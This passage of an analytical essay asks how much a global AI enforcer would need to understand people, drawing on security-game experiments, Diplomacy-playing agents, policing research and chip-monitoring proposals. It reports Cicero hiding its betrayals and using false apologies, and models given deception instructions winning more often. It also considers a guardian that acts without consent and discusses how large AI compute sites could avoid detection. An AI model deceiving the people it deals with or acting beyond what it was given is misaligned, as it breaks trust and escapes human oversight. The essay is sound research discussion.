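Most people choose neither perfectly nor at random. The standard model of the ground in between is quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If *U*ₜ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *t*, the probability that he attacks it is

exp(λ*U*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(λ*U*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all the targets. The parameter λ measures his rationality. At zero he picks targets at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best one.

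With λ = 1 in the two-site game, the defender's best plan is to guard the first site about 88 percent of the time, which reduces her average loss to about 0.69. Against a perfectly rational attacker, she loses 0.88 with the same plan. This plan is more cautious than leaving the second site open, which offers a larger possible gain but risks a larger loss.

To use this model, the defender has to estimate λ, and she may know very little about her attackers. In 2012, Pita and his co-authors designed an algorithm called MATCH to avoid this problem. MATCH starts from the target a perfectly rational attacker would choose and limits the damage if he chooses another. For each point the attacker loses by his mistake, the defender may lose no more than β points. Setting β to zero gives the same worst-case guarantee as minimax, and a very large β gives the plan for a perfectly rational opponent. MATCH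 doesn't require a theory of why people make mistakes, but it does require the attacker's payoffs, so the defender still has to know what he wants.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with a plan based on quantal response. They recruited 363 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who played 8,823 games in total. Each player saw eight gates, the payoffs for both sides, and the probability that one of three guards would be at each gate. Players had unlimited time and could earn a bonus for good results. MATCH did significantly better on 42 of 100 new sets of payoffs and the quantal response plan did significantly better on 6, with no clear difference on the other 52.

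A poor estimate of λ might have explained this, so the researchers re-estimated it from the players' own choices in each of 15 of the 42 sets where MATCH had done better. MATCH still did better in 8 of the 15, and the quantal response plan did better in none. The new estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a parameter that was supposed to measure how rational people are depended heavily on the payoffs they faced.

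The following year, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, made a new case for modelling, with a simpler picture of the attacker. Their model is called SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response. Instead of calculating expected payoffs, the attacker gives each target a score,

*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*r* + *w*₃*p*,

and the score takes the place of the expected payoff in the exponential formula. The researchers estimated the three weights from 33 people who had played 10 games. They came to −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. With these weights, ten more percentage points of coverage cut the odds of an attack on a target, relative to any other, to a little over a third. It would take between two and three extra points of reward to tempt the attackers back.

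SUQR's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51 percent of the payoff sets tested, compared with 8 percent for quantal response. For a version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's payoffs, the figure was 44 percent. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also found that SUQR clearly outperformed plain quantal response when the offenders were opportunists.

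Nguyen's team then used SUQR to plan patrols and compared the results with MATCH's in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. The table shows how many sets of payoffs each approach did significantly better on, with the earlier experiment in the first row.

| Players and game | Model | Model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets (Pita and colleagues) | Quantal response | 6 | 52 | 42 |
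| Online workers, 8 targets | SUQR | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | SUQR | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, weights from the 8-target game | SUQR | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | SUQR | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets, MATCH improved with SUQR | SUQR | 5 | 14 | 3 |

Modelling people clearly helped in these games once the model was good, but it is hard to judge how much from the number of wins alone. In the first comparison with SUQR, the SUQR plan had the better average in 16 of the 22 sets of payoffs, but in 8 of those 16 its lead was at most 0.4 points, on a payoff scale from −10 to 10. The researchers had also picked payoffs for which the competing plans differed, so a defender in an arbitrary situation should probably expect a smaller benefit. In the last row, MATCH combines its caution with psychology by borrowing SUQR's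 scores and using SUQR to choose β, and most of the gap disappears.

The 27 experts, who had served in an elite unit of Israel's Intelligence Corps, stood in for the professional adversaries a security agency might face. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers on the quantal response measure (a λ of 0.91 versus 0.77), but still far from perfectly rational. A plan that assumed perfect rationality did worse against them than the SUQR plan in all 22 sets of payoffs, even though the SUQR plan used weights learned from the online workers.

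These results count against the idea that a guardian needs superhuman insight to benefit from psychology. A model with three parameters, based on 33 people, was enough to gain some advantage over trained intelligence staff. The experiments don't settle whether a much deeper model would gain much more. There is also no reason to expect the parameters to carry over to a rival AI, which might make fewer mistakes than a person or quite different ones.

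A perfect predictor would do better than any of these plans. If the guardian of the two sites knew tonight's target, it could send the patrol there and avoid the whole 0.75 loss. But this changes the order of play, because the guardian now moves after the attacker has chosen. It could get the same advantage by watching him load his van. A guardian with the surveillance powers Goertzel describes might often see an attack coming without being able to explain the attacker's motive.

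### Attackers who learn

In those experiments, the players' successes and failures didn't affect the patrols they faced later. A real smuggler who gets through will probably try the same route again, and the police will change their patrols in response. *A Game of Thrones*, by Kar, Fang and colleagues, studied this kind of repeated contest with a poaching game. Each player chose one of 25 squares on a map of a wildlife park to set a snare for a hippopotamus, while nine rangers each protected one square. The researchers ran 20 experiments, which took 2.3 weeks each on average. About 38 people played all five rounds of each experiment.

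Players learned from experience. They chose a similar target in the next round about 75 percent of the time after succeeding and about 52 percent of the time after failing. Targets counted as similar if they were alike in number of animals, coverage, penalty and distance from the poacher's starting point.

The researchers built this habit into a model, SHARP. For each kind of target, SHARP takes the number of successful attacks minus the number of failures, and divides by the total. Six successes and two failures give 0.5. The average of these figures over all the rounds so far is the target's attractiveness. When attractiveness is high, poachers in the model give more weight to the animals there and less to the guards and the distance. For a kind of target that players have not yet encountered, SHARP uses figures from the five most similar kinds. It also keeps these adjustments small in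 the early rounds, when there is little data on how people respond.

In the first round the rangers used maximin, which is minimax stated in terms of payoffs instead of losses. From the second round on, each model planned patrols from the data collected so far. Every model except SHARP then did significantly worse than continuing with maximin. On one map in the second round, the rangers' average payoff was −0.18 with maximin, −0.10 with SHARP and −5.26 with an updated version of SUQR, so SHARP's gain over maximin was much smaller than the updated SUQR's loss. The updated SUQR eventually did better than maximin, but it needed all five rounds to make up for its early losses on one map and never did on the other.

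The models failed because the first round had shown players only a narrow range of situations. Planning new patrols meant predicting how people would respond to levels of coverage that nobody had tested, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. When fitted to the first round, the original SUQR wrongly gave coverage a positive weight, as if guards attracted poachers. A defender who relied on it would guard the same squares every day and leave the rest permanently open.

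Kar and colleagues fixed the problem by accounting for how people perceive probabilities. Their players treated low and medium chances of capture as lower than they were, and high chances as higher. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of choice under risk, predicts instead that people exaggerate small probabilities. The study of opportunistic crime found a similar conflict with prospect theory. A defender who relied on that theory to predict attackers might therefore also have been wrong about them.

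A guardian would be in the same position as those rangers whenever it started to enforce a new ban. If the ban were on releasing a plague, the guardian couldn't let offenders succeed even once to collect data. It would need either a cautious plan or a model that works in unfamiliar situations. This is a better argument for deep understanding than the fact that offenders adapt, because simple statistical models are often unreliable outside the conditions they were trained on. But the understanding missing here wasn't superhuman, since any ranger could have told the programmers that poachers don't go looking for guards.

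### Patrols in the field

Several agencies have used these methods outside the laboratory. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) lists systems that schedule canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, US Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour, and patrols against poachers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Many early deployments assumed a perfectly rational attacker. The Coast Guard's PROTECT was the first deployed system to use quantal response.

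An agency's use of a system is weak evidence that the system's model of attackers is good. The Ugandan system, PAWS, was originally based on a version of SUQR that learns a separate set of weights from each attack. In the hippopotamus game, this version did worst of all the models on both maps where the researchers tried it. That result gives some reason to doubt the model, though real poachers may be easier to predict than people playing a game at home for a few dollars.

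Wildlife parks are among the more promising places to model offenders. De Nittis and Trovò point out that poachers strike often, put less effort into watching the patrols, and leave plenty of data. A terrorist group planning a single attack on an airport has more reason to be careful and gives the police far less to learn from. A guardian would face the same imbalance, because it could learn most about the offenders who each do the least harm. It would have few past cases to study and fewer mistakes to exploit when trying to prevent a rare, carefully planned catastrophe, which favours a plan that doesn't depend on either.

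### The cost of misjudging the attacker

A defender who does use a model may badly misjudge the attacker's rationality. In *Beyond Best Response* (August 2026), Rahman, Sayed and colleagues tested how much this matters in a computer security game. The defender places decoys in a network, and the attacker chooses one machine without knowing which are real. The researchers compared a plan based on quantal response with the standard plan for a perfectly rational attacker. They gave simulated attackers six values of λ between 0.5 and 50, and had the defender assume each of those values in turn. With four versions of the game, this made 144 combinations.

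The quantal response plan did better in all 144, even when the defender's estimate was a hundred times too high or too low. But in the version the paper describes in most detail, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. The paper also reports gains of 46 to 175 percent, but these come from a separate test of 25 settings that rescaled the payoffs each time, and they are a poor guide to the margins in the main comparison.

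The advantage came mainly from ties. The standard theory assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between several targets will choose the one that hurts the defender least. A plan that is optimal on this assumption tends to create many ties, because they appear harmless. Attackers who choose at random among equally attractive machines then do more damage than the defender expected. In another version of the game, which used an older system for scoring the machines' weaknesses, the defender lost about 17 points by relying on this assumption. She could have avoided that loss without any insight into hackers, by not assuming they would break ties in her favour.

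The quantal response plan also did well against simulated attackers whose errors followed other patterns. It lost by only 0.12 to 0.24 points to attackers who concentrated on the single best target. Rahman and colleagues used no human players and mainly compared the plan with the perfect-rationality plan rather than minimax or MATCH, so their results don't show how much a defender would gain by studying people. The results do suggest that a defender loses little by allowing for some error, even with a poor idea of how much to expect.

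### When the attacker wants something else

The two-site game assumed that the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender. Suppose instead that he only wants to attack the second site. Minimax still limits the defender's loss to 0.75, because that calculation depends only on her own losses. But if she knows what he wants, she can keep the patrol at the second site and lose nothing. If she is wrong and he attacks the first site, she loses 3. Compared with minimax, knowing his aims reduces her loss by 0.75, while misjudging them increases it by 2.25. Both changes are much larger than the 0.25 difference in the earlier case, where only his rationality was in question.

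An attacker's mistakes can also become dangerous to the defender when their interests are not directly opposed. In a zero-sum game, any mistake by the attacker helps the defender. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, give an example where a mistake hurts her badly. One action is worth 1 to the attacker and another is worth 0.9, whatever the defender does. If she is sure he will choose the better one, her best reply earns her 1.1. If he chooses the other by mistake, she loses 99 with the same reply. A guardian might face this problem with an amateur biologist who means no harm but accidentally lets a germ escape.

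A defender who doesn't know what an attacker wants can try to infer it from how he responds to different patrols. This is easier if he makes mistakes. A perfectly rational attacker's choice reveals which target he likes best but not by how much, and in the worst case the number of observations needed to work out his payoffs grows exponentially with the size of the game. An attacker who follows quantal response reveals more, because how often he chooses each target depends on how much he values it. If he attacks two targets almost equally often, they must be worth nearly the same to him. Wu and colleagues proved that a defender who could see the exact frequencies would need to try only as many strategies as she has actions. With a limited sample of his choices, she would need more observations but could still avoid the exponential growth.

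This method works well for an online shop that wants to test prices. It suits a guardian less, because it requires trying out different levels of protection and letting people respond. A guardian shouldn't leave smallpox samples unlocked to find out who would take them. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as what people write, buy and say to each other, which is hard to interpret without some understanding of human motives. An ordinary understanding is enough for most offences, such as ivory poaching, where the motive is obvious.

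Żychowski and Mańdziuk argue that defenders seldom know their opponents' payoffs, and that psychologists don't agree on which model of human error fits best. So they trained a neural network to estimate from past results how well a patrol plan would do, with no information about what the attackers wanted or how they reasoned. In 90 simulated games, it did better than existing methods against attackers who were not perfectly rational. But it learned from 5,000 examples for each game, and a guardian trying to prevent pandemics could not reasonably wait for 5,000 attempts to start one.

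Minimax is less useful still when the defender needs other people's active help, as a player needs allies in the board game Diplomacy.

### Moves that nobody listed

The minimax guarantee covers only the attacks the defender included in her calculation. Suppose the attacker in the two-site game discovers a third site, where a successful attack would make the defender lose 5 points, and she doesn't know it exists. She never patrols it, so she loses 5 points every time he attacks there. If she had known about it, she could have guarded it 62.5 percent of the time and the first site 37.5 percent of the time, limiting her expected loss to 1.875 points. Learning about the third site in time reduces her expected loss by more than 3 points, over ten times what she could gain in the original game from knowing that attackers chose at random.

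The experiments could not measure this danger, because they gave every player a fixed list of gates, squares or machines. Nobody could dig a tunnel to a ninth gate or bribe a guard. Real offenders do such things. When a government bans a drug, chemists alter the molecule slightly and sell the result until that is banned too. Before September 2001, airlines generally expected hijackers to land the plane and make demands, and told their crews to cooperate. Those instructions allowed for neither the tactic of flying airliners into buildings nor the aims of the hijackers who did it.

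Much of the knowledge needed to find such moves in advance isn't about people. A guardian that wanted to anticipate new biological weapons would mostly need to know what organisms can do, how somebody might modify them, and what laboratory equipment that would take. It could search through these possibilities without considering anyone's motives. Understanding motives becomes useful when the search finds more possible attacks than the guardian can prepare for, because it can then start with the ones somebody might want to carry out.

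The guardian has to think of every serious attack before anyone tries it, while thousands of offenders, thinking separately, need only one that it has missed. This supports the premise that a global enforcer must be better than any human at something. To prevent attacks that depend on technology, it would mainly need to be better at technical invention and at patiently checking an enormous number of possibilities. But frauds and coups work by persuading people, exploiting their loyalties and finding gaps in the rules of institutions, so a guardian that had to prevent them would need to be as inventive about human society as the people plotting them.

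Even under a rule as broad as the Chemical Weapons Convention's, inspectors still have to think of looking for a new poison.

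## Keeping the cooperation of everyone else

Police depend heavily on people who aren't trying to evade them. Victims and witnesses report crimes, officials share records, governments let foreign inspectors in, and most people obey most laws when nobody is watching. A guardian without this help would have to find out for itself what people now tell the police voluntarily.

The guardian's relations with the people whose cooperation it needs are not zero-sum. When a farmer reports that somebody has stolen a lorryload of fertiliser, both he and the guardian gain. A minimax plan is poorly suited to dealing with him because it is designed to protect the guardian against the person who most wants to hurt it.

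Suppose everyone in a town speaks the same language, either A or B, and the guardian can staff its telephone line in only one of them. A call is worth 1 to each side if the operator understands it and 0 otherwise. By choosing at random, the guardian gets 0.5 on average whichever language the town speaks, which is the most it can guarantee. If it knows the language, it gets 1. The payoffs don't show which language to choose, because they would be the same if the town spoke the other one. So even a brilliant strategist who knew nothing about the town would have to guess the language, which any child living there would know.

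### A game that depends on allies

The board game Diplomacy is an unusually clean test of how much such knowledge matters. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. The winner is the player who gets 18. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. Players need support from each other's armies to make much progress, though only one of them can win. In the "no-press" version they aren't allowed to talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

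The game is zero-sum overall because the players' scores always add up to the same total, but two players can still gain together at the expense of a third. A player who plans for the worst case, in which the other six unite against her, would turn down every alliance and probably lose anyway.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built an agent called DORA that learned entirely by playing against itself, with no records of human games. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, inviting top players of this version to practise against DORA as much as they liked. In the 26 games that counted, DORA averaged 78 percent after a statistical correction to reduce the effect of luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria.

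DORA's play was superhuman, but it lacked the minimax guarantee, which requires solving the game exactly. A program the researchers trained to exploit DORA beat it about 90 percent of the time.

The researchers also trained a version of DORA for the seven-player game and played one copy against six copies of another program. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent each. Two older programs, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human games. A relative of DORA had also started from human play before training against itself.

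| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA's relative, started from human play | 2.2% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA's relative, started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA scored less than an equal share when it played alone among copies of SearchBot. But SearchBot did far worse alone among copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply the weaker player. DORA even did badly among copies of a program that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training.

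This is probably because the game has several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Suppose France and Germany want to push an enemy out of a province between them. One must attack, and the other must support that exact attack. Either arrangement works, but if both attack or both support, the enemy stays. A player who has learned one arrangement will keep failing among players who have learned the other. This problem doesn't arise in a two-player zero-sum game, where DORA could learn any minimax strategy because they all give the same guarantee against every opponent.

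### Tying the plan to human habits

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that more computing power would not solve this. If agents invented a language from scratch, they would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they practised.

Their next agent, Diplodocus, starts from a model that imitates human players. The model estimates how often people would choose each possible action in a given position. Diplodocus looks for actions with a high expected score but accepts a penalty for straying from what people do. If people choose action *a* with probability τ(*a*), and its expected score is *Q*(*a*), then the agent's probability of choosing it is roughly proportional to

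τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/*c*),

where *c* is the size of the penalty. This is the quantal response formula with each option weighted by its popularity, and 1/*c* in place of λ.

Suppose people choose one action 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. If both have the same expected score, the agent will choose them in the same proportions, however small the penalty is. If the rarer action scores 0.1 higher and *c* is also 0.1, the agent will choose the rarer action about 23 percent of the time. If *c* is only 0.01, the agent will choose it almost always. The agent therefore follows human habit when the actions are about equally good, and departs from it when there is a clear reason to.

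Diplodocus predicts the other players by treating them as a mixture of people who mostly follow habit and people who play closer to the best strategy. When choosing its own moves, it applies a small penalty for departing from human play, except on the first turn, when a larger penalty makes its opening look more human.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game had six people and one program. The players knew a program was taking part but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 percent, and DORA averaged 13 percent. On a rating that also accounts for opponents' strength, the Diplodocus versions ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd.

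The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is unlikely to be luck, since the standard error was four percentage points for each version of Diplodocus and three for DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show conclusively that Diplodocus was better than the best people. DORA had beaten experts in the two-player game, but it was only about average when it had to fit in with people, with a score of 13 percent, close to an equal share.

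An agent that learns from people can also lose what it learned. The researchers trained another agent that began by imitating people and then learned by self-play, with no penalty for abandoning human habits. Its moves became less like human moves as training went on. A guardian that learned human customs once and then planned for decades with its own simulations might drift in the same way, unless it kept comparing its expectations with what people did.

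### Trust as something to exploit

An agent that fits in with human conventions can also use them against people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the full game with negotiation. In one no-press game he played Austria, and Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. Diplodocus then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they needed no support. He read this as an offer to work together and accepted, but when he left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus attacked him at once.

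Cicero's designers made its messages generally match its plans. When it was about to betray another player, a filter removed the honest messages because sending them would have hurt its position, so the victim heard nothing. If it still needed that player afterwards, it would often apologise in the next round and claim not to have seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra thought it had probably learned this from people who had written the same thing after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use it on the same player twice. A guardian would have trouble using it even once on each of 8 billion people, because they would tell each other about it.

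Even so, Cicero did not win mainly by talking. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but its difficulty with deception and persuasion limited its communication with them. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model ended the game with far fewer supply centres when the players could negotiate than when they couldn't.

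The best language models have since improved at this. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler game of conquest in which four players make non-binding private deals. The 40 human participants, all from one university, won 41.5 percent of their games against three AI opponents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent from the same starting positions, a difference small enough to be chance. A mixed group of models won 22.2 percent of games with negotiation, and 12.3 percent when the researchers shut one model out of all negotiations.

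Telling a model to deceive when necessary raised the win rate to 32.7 percent, which is evidence against the hope that skill at cooperation will make an AI trustworthy. But these games end with a single winner, and a player who has broken a promise faces no consequences afterward. A guardian with a 200-year term would have to keep dealing with the people it had lied to, at least while it needed their help.

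### Why people obey the police

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since 1990 that people obey the law partly because they see the authorities as legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed. On his account, people judge legitimacy largely by how the police and courts treat them. They want a chance to give their side of the story, neutral decisions, respect, and some sign that the official means well. Researchers call such treatment procedural justice. It matters for a guardian because people who feel obliged to obey need less watching than people who only fear being caught.

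The meta-analysis *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* combined 196 results from 64 studies. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and people who regarded them as legitimate were more likely to obey. Both links also appeared in studies that followed people over time. The direct link between fair treatment and obedience was weak and did not appear reliably in those studies.

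Programmes in which the police deliberately change how they treat people are a better test of cause and effect. According to an earlier review described in the same article, such programmes improved people's satisfaction with the police, compliance and cooperation, but did not make them regard the police as more legitimate. This is a problem for Tyler's theory, in which fair treatment leads people to obey by making the police seem legitimate. It is more encouraging for a guardian, which might get people's help by treating them decently even if they never accepted its right to rule.

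The police receive a lot of help from the public. *'To whom am I speaking?'* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1988 British survey in which 56 percent of people had contacted the police at least once in the previous 14 months, though some of them presumably only wanted directions. The share of crimes that police solve with information from the public would be a better measure, but it is hard to define because one conviction may depend on a phone call, a camera and a confession. Still, the police would not know about many burglaries if the victims had not called them.

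### The same words from a machine

Even if a guardian copied the manners of a good police officer perfectly, people might respond to it differently. Bradford and his co-authors asked people in the UK to read an online chat in which a woman reports either graffiti or a burglary. Half read that the operator was a human called Robin, and half that it was a chatbot called Bobbybot. The conversation was otherwise the same.

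Readers thought the human treated Jane more fairly, by about a third of a standard deviation, and explained the decision more clearly. When the crime was graffiti, they judged a human who only recorded it to be at least as fair as a chatbot that sent an officer. One possible reason is that people normally take polite treatment as a sign that somebody sees them as worthy of respect, and they may not believe a machine can do that.

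The study probably exaggerates the preference somewhat. The researchers recruited 640 people but left out 65 of the 320 who had read about Robin, because those readers thought Robin was a machine. Nobody in the Bobbybot group mistook it for a human. The readers who remained in the Robin group may therefore have been the ones who found the chat most human. A machine also has some reason to behave well, because readers' judgements of how fairly the operator had treated Jane strongly predicted whether they thought the outcome was fair, for both Bobbybot and Robin.

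In a UK survey of 10,114 people, 61.3 percent supported police use of AI (Sheffield Hallam University, *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing*, 2025). While 54.9 percent trusted the police to use AI to support decisions, only 36 percent trusted AI to make policing decisions independently. Acceptance was highest for uses such as identifying terrorists and people who sexually exploit children, and lowest for automating core services such as emergency calls. The public would probably support what a limited guardian was trying to prevent but object to it acting on its own. Nearly 40 percent of respondents would not give personal data to train such systems, so a guardian that relied on volunteers would have less data on some people than on others.

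More recent surveys show a similar split. In January 2026 a University of Reading survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales found that almost 80 percent were comfortable with police using facial recognition to look for people on watchlists, but only about 55 percent trusted the police to use it responsibly. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports a poll from the following month that found support for facial recognition but clear discomfort with AI chatbots in policing.

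Officials may also be reluctant to cooperate. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes interviews with 40 people who worked for Police Scotland. They disliked tools such as facial recognition and predictive risk assessment, and worried that a growing reliance on data would erode community policing. A guardian that needed their records would have to address that worry or take the records without asking.

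### A guardian that asks nobody

Perhaps a sufficiently powerful guardian could do without any of this help. It could use cameras instead of witnesses and send robots into laboratories without permission, and it wouldn't matter whether people thought it legitimate if they couldn't resist it. SearchBot's result lends this idea some support. It played by human conventions and scored 1.1 percent among six DORAs, which followed their own. A dominant guardian could likewise set its own rules and leave people to learn them, as drivers learn what traffic lights mean.

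But no guardian would start out in that position. People would have to build it and give it control of the cameras and robots, and governments would have to let them. Even later, Goertzel's Nanny couldn't take this route without breaking its own rules, because it is supposed to avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose.

Force also makes evidence harder to interpret, because people who hate the guardian hide more from it. Suppose all 8,000 violators worldwide in the earlier example hide what they are doing. If most people trust the guardian, and only one innocent person in a million hides things from it, about half of those hiding something are violators. If people hate it and one in a hundred hides things, 80 million innocent people cover their windows and encrypt their messages, and only one hider in 10,000 is a violator. The guardian could search them all, but many would be hiding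 a love affair or a political meeting, and the search would give them and their neighbours a better reason to hide things next time.

Total surveillance could in principle make hiding impossible, but it would not record the suspicion of a laboratory technician who noticed something odd about a colleague and said nothing. Wrongly flagged people would also have less reason to explain themselves, and their explanations are often the quickest way to clear them. The guardian could replace some of this testimony by inferring what people think from what they do, but that would require a deeper model of humans than it would need if people were willing to talk. Doing without cooperation therefore increases the need for some kinds of understanding while reducing the need for others.

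The loss of freedom is harder to calculate. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that a powerful AI that had to police human values should be ethically better than people, because people do terrible things to one another and a machine that copied them would do the same with more intelligence. But somebody has to tell the machine what to aim for, even though people are confused about their own ideals and disagree with one another. And if the machine succeeds, people may lose some of their autonomy, which Price and Vold consider an important part of being human.

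They think people were right to give up some freedoms, such as keeping slaves or sending children to work in factories. But they also ask whether people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo", where machines might restrict them so skillfully that nobody would notice. In their view, giving machines general intelligence means giving them moral authority too.

A limited guardian tries to avoid that conclusion by enforcing very few rules. This works only if it can also limit how closely it watches people. To find a single forbidden fermenter without anyone's help, it would have to look inside every shed in the world, and enforcing ten more rules would hardly increase the intrusion. If people reported suspicious fermenters, it could leave most sheds alone. People's freedom under a guardian may therefore depend more on their willingness to help it than on how many rules it enforces.

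### Customs and individual minds

The evidence suggests that a guardian could get most of the cooperation it needs by knowing what people in a given society usually do and expect. Diplodocus played against anonymous opponents, so it could not have studied them individually beforehand, but it had learned how people in general tend to play. BRBot, a simpler program trained to respond as well as possible to the researchers' imitation model, averaged 23 percent in the tournament and came sixth. Procedural justice also requires only ordinary understanding, since a police officer can let someone finish speaking without knowing his personal history.

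A guardian would need this knowledge about many societies. In a 2019 survey cited by *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 67 percent of respondents in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 50 percent in the US, 48 percent in the UK and 38 percent in Germany. A guardian that behaved in Berlin as people expected in Shanghai would probably lose some people's cooperation. No single person knows the customs of every country, so in this sense the guardian's understanding would have to be superhuman. But local people already have this kind of knowledge and could supply much of it.

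Records of how people behave towards human police would be an imperfect guide to how they would behave towards a machine with a guardian's powers, as the difference between Robin and Bobbybot shows. People have no settled customs yet for living under such a machine. The machine would have to learn those customs as they formed, and its own behaviour would help to shape them.

A few relationships depend on particular people. If a president refuses to admit inspectors, knowing what presidents usually do won't help much, and the guardian may have to work out what this one is afraid of. Diplomats try this now with a human understanding of other people, and they sometimes fail. A guardian that had to succeed every time would need either a better understanding of that president than the diplomats have or a way to inspect the site without his cooperation.

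## Finding and restraining rival AI systems

A guardian's most dangerous opponent might be another AI system. How useful knowledge of people is against such a rival depends on how far its development has got. Before the rival exists, the guardian's opponents are the people who want to build it. If the guardian finds a finished program that isn't yet running, it has to work out what the program would do, which is mostly a question about software. A program that is already running may get people to do things for it, and then the guardian has to understand both the program and the people.

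### Watching the builders

Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Most proposals for international limits on AI development rely on these physical needs, because an inspector can count chips without trusting their owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and finds that enforcement involves three jobs: preventing anyone unsupervised from acquiring new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure that supervised chips do only permitted work.

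New chips are comparatively easy to follow because so few firms can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Without any theory of why people want chips, a guardian could watch those factories, track every chip to its destination, and supervise it there with cameras, power meters and inspectors. If the guardian still had doubts, it could cut the electricity.

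Undeclared chips are harder to find, and the difficulty grows quickly as sites get smaller. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | What shows on the outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 other data centres of at least this size; on power records, also smelters and paper mills |
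| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones. These figures assume that nobody is hiding data centres. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice, though hiding the larger size would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that can supply that much, so a government might run such a site without drawing power from the public grid.

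The same work estimates that each year chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. If that continues, a 10 MW site built five years from now will have roughly ten times the computing power of one built today. A satellite that can barely detect a 10 MW site would then miss sites roughly ten times as powerful as those it misses now.

Research needs far less hardware than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques behind two large language models, which found that researchers had developed about half of the techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A satellite could not find so few chips, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need a bigger and more visible computer before it could threaten anyone.

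### The people who know where the chips are

When a site is too small to stand out from the air, the guardian can seek information from people who have been inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, hardware vendors and cooling technicians, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that whistleblowers and supply-chain records could reveal a project even if its builders spread the training over many small sites, which makes inspections less effective.

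Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. He thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects. He suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and paying them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Recruiting an informant requires some idea of what he wants and fears, but a recruiter doesn't need superhuman understanding to see that a technician might want his children out of the country before he talks.

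Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could plausibly advance the most capable AI, few enough for a guardian to notice what they are all doing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. He could infer this without knowing anyone's private motives, because physicists normally publish their work and a whole field would not stop by accident.

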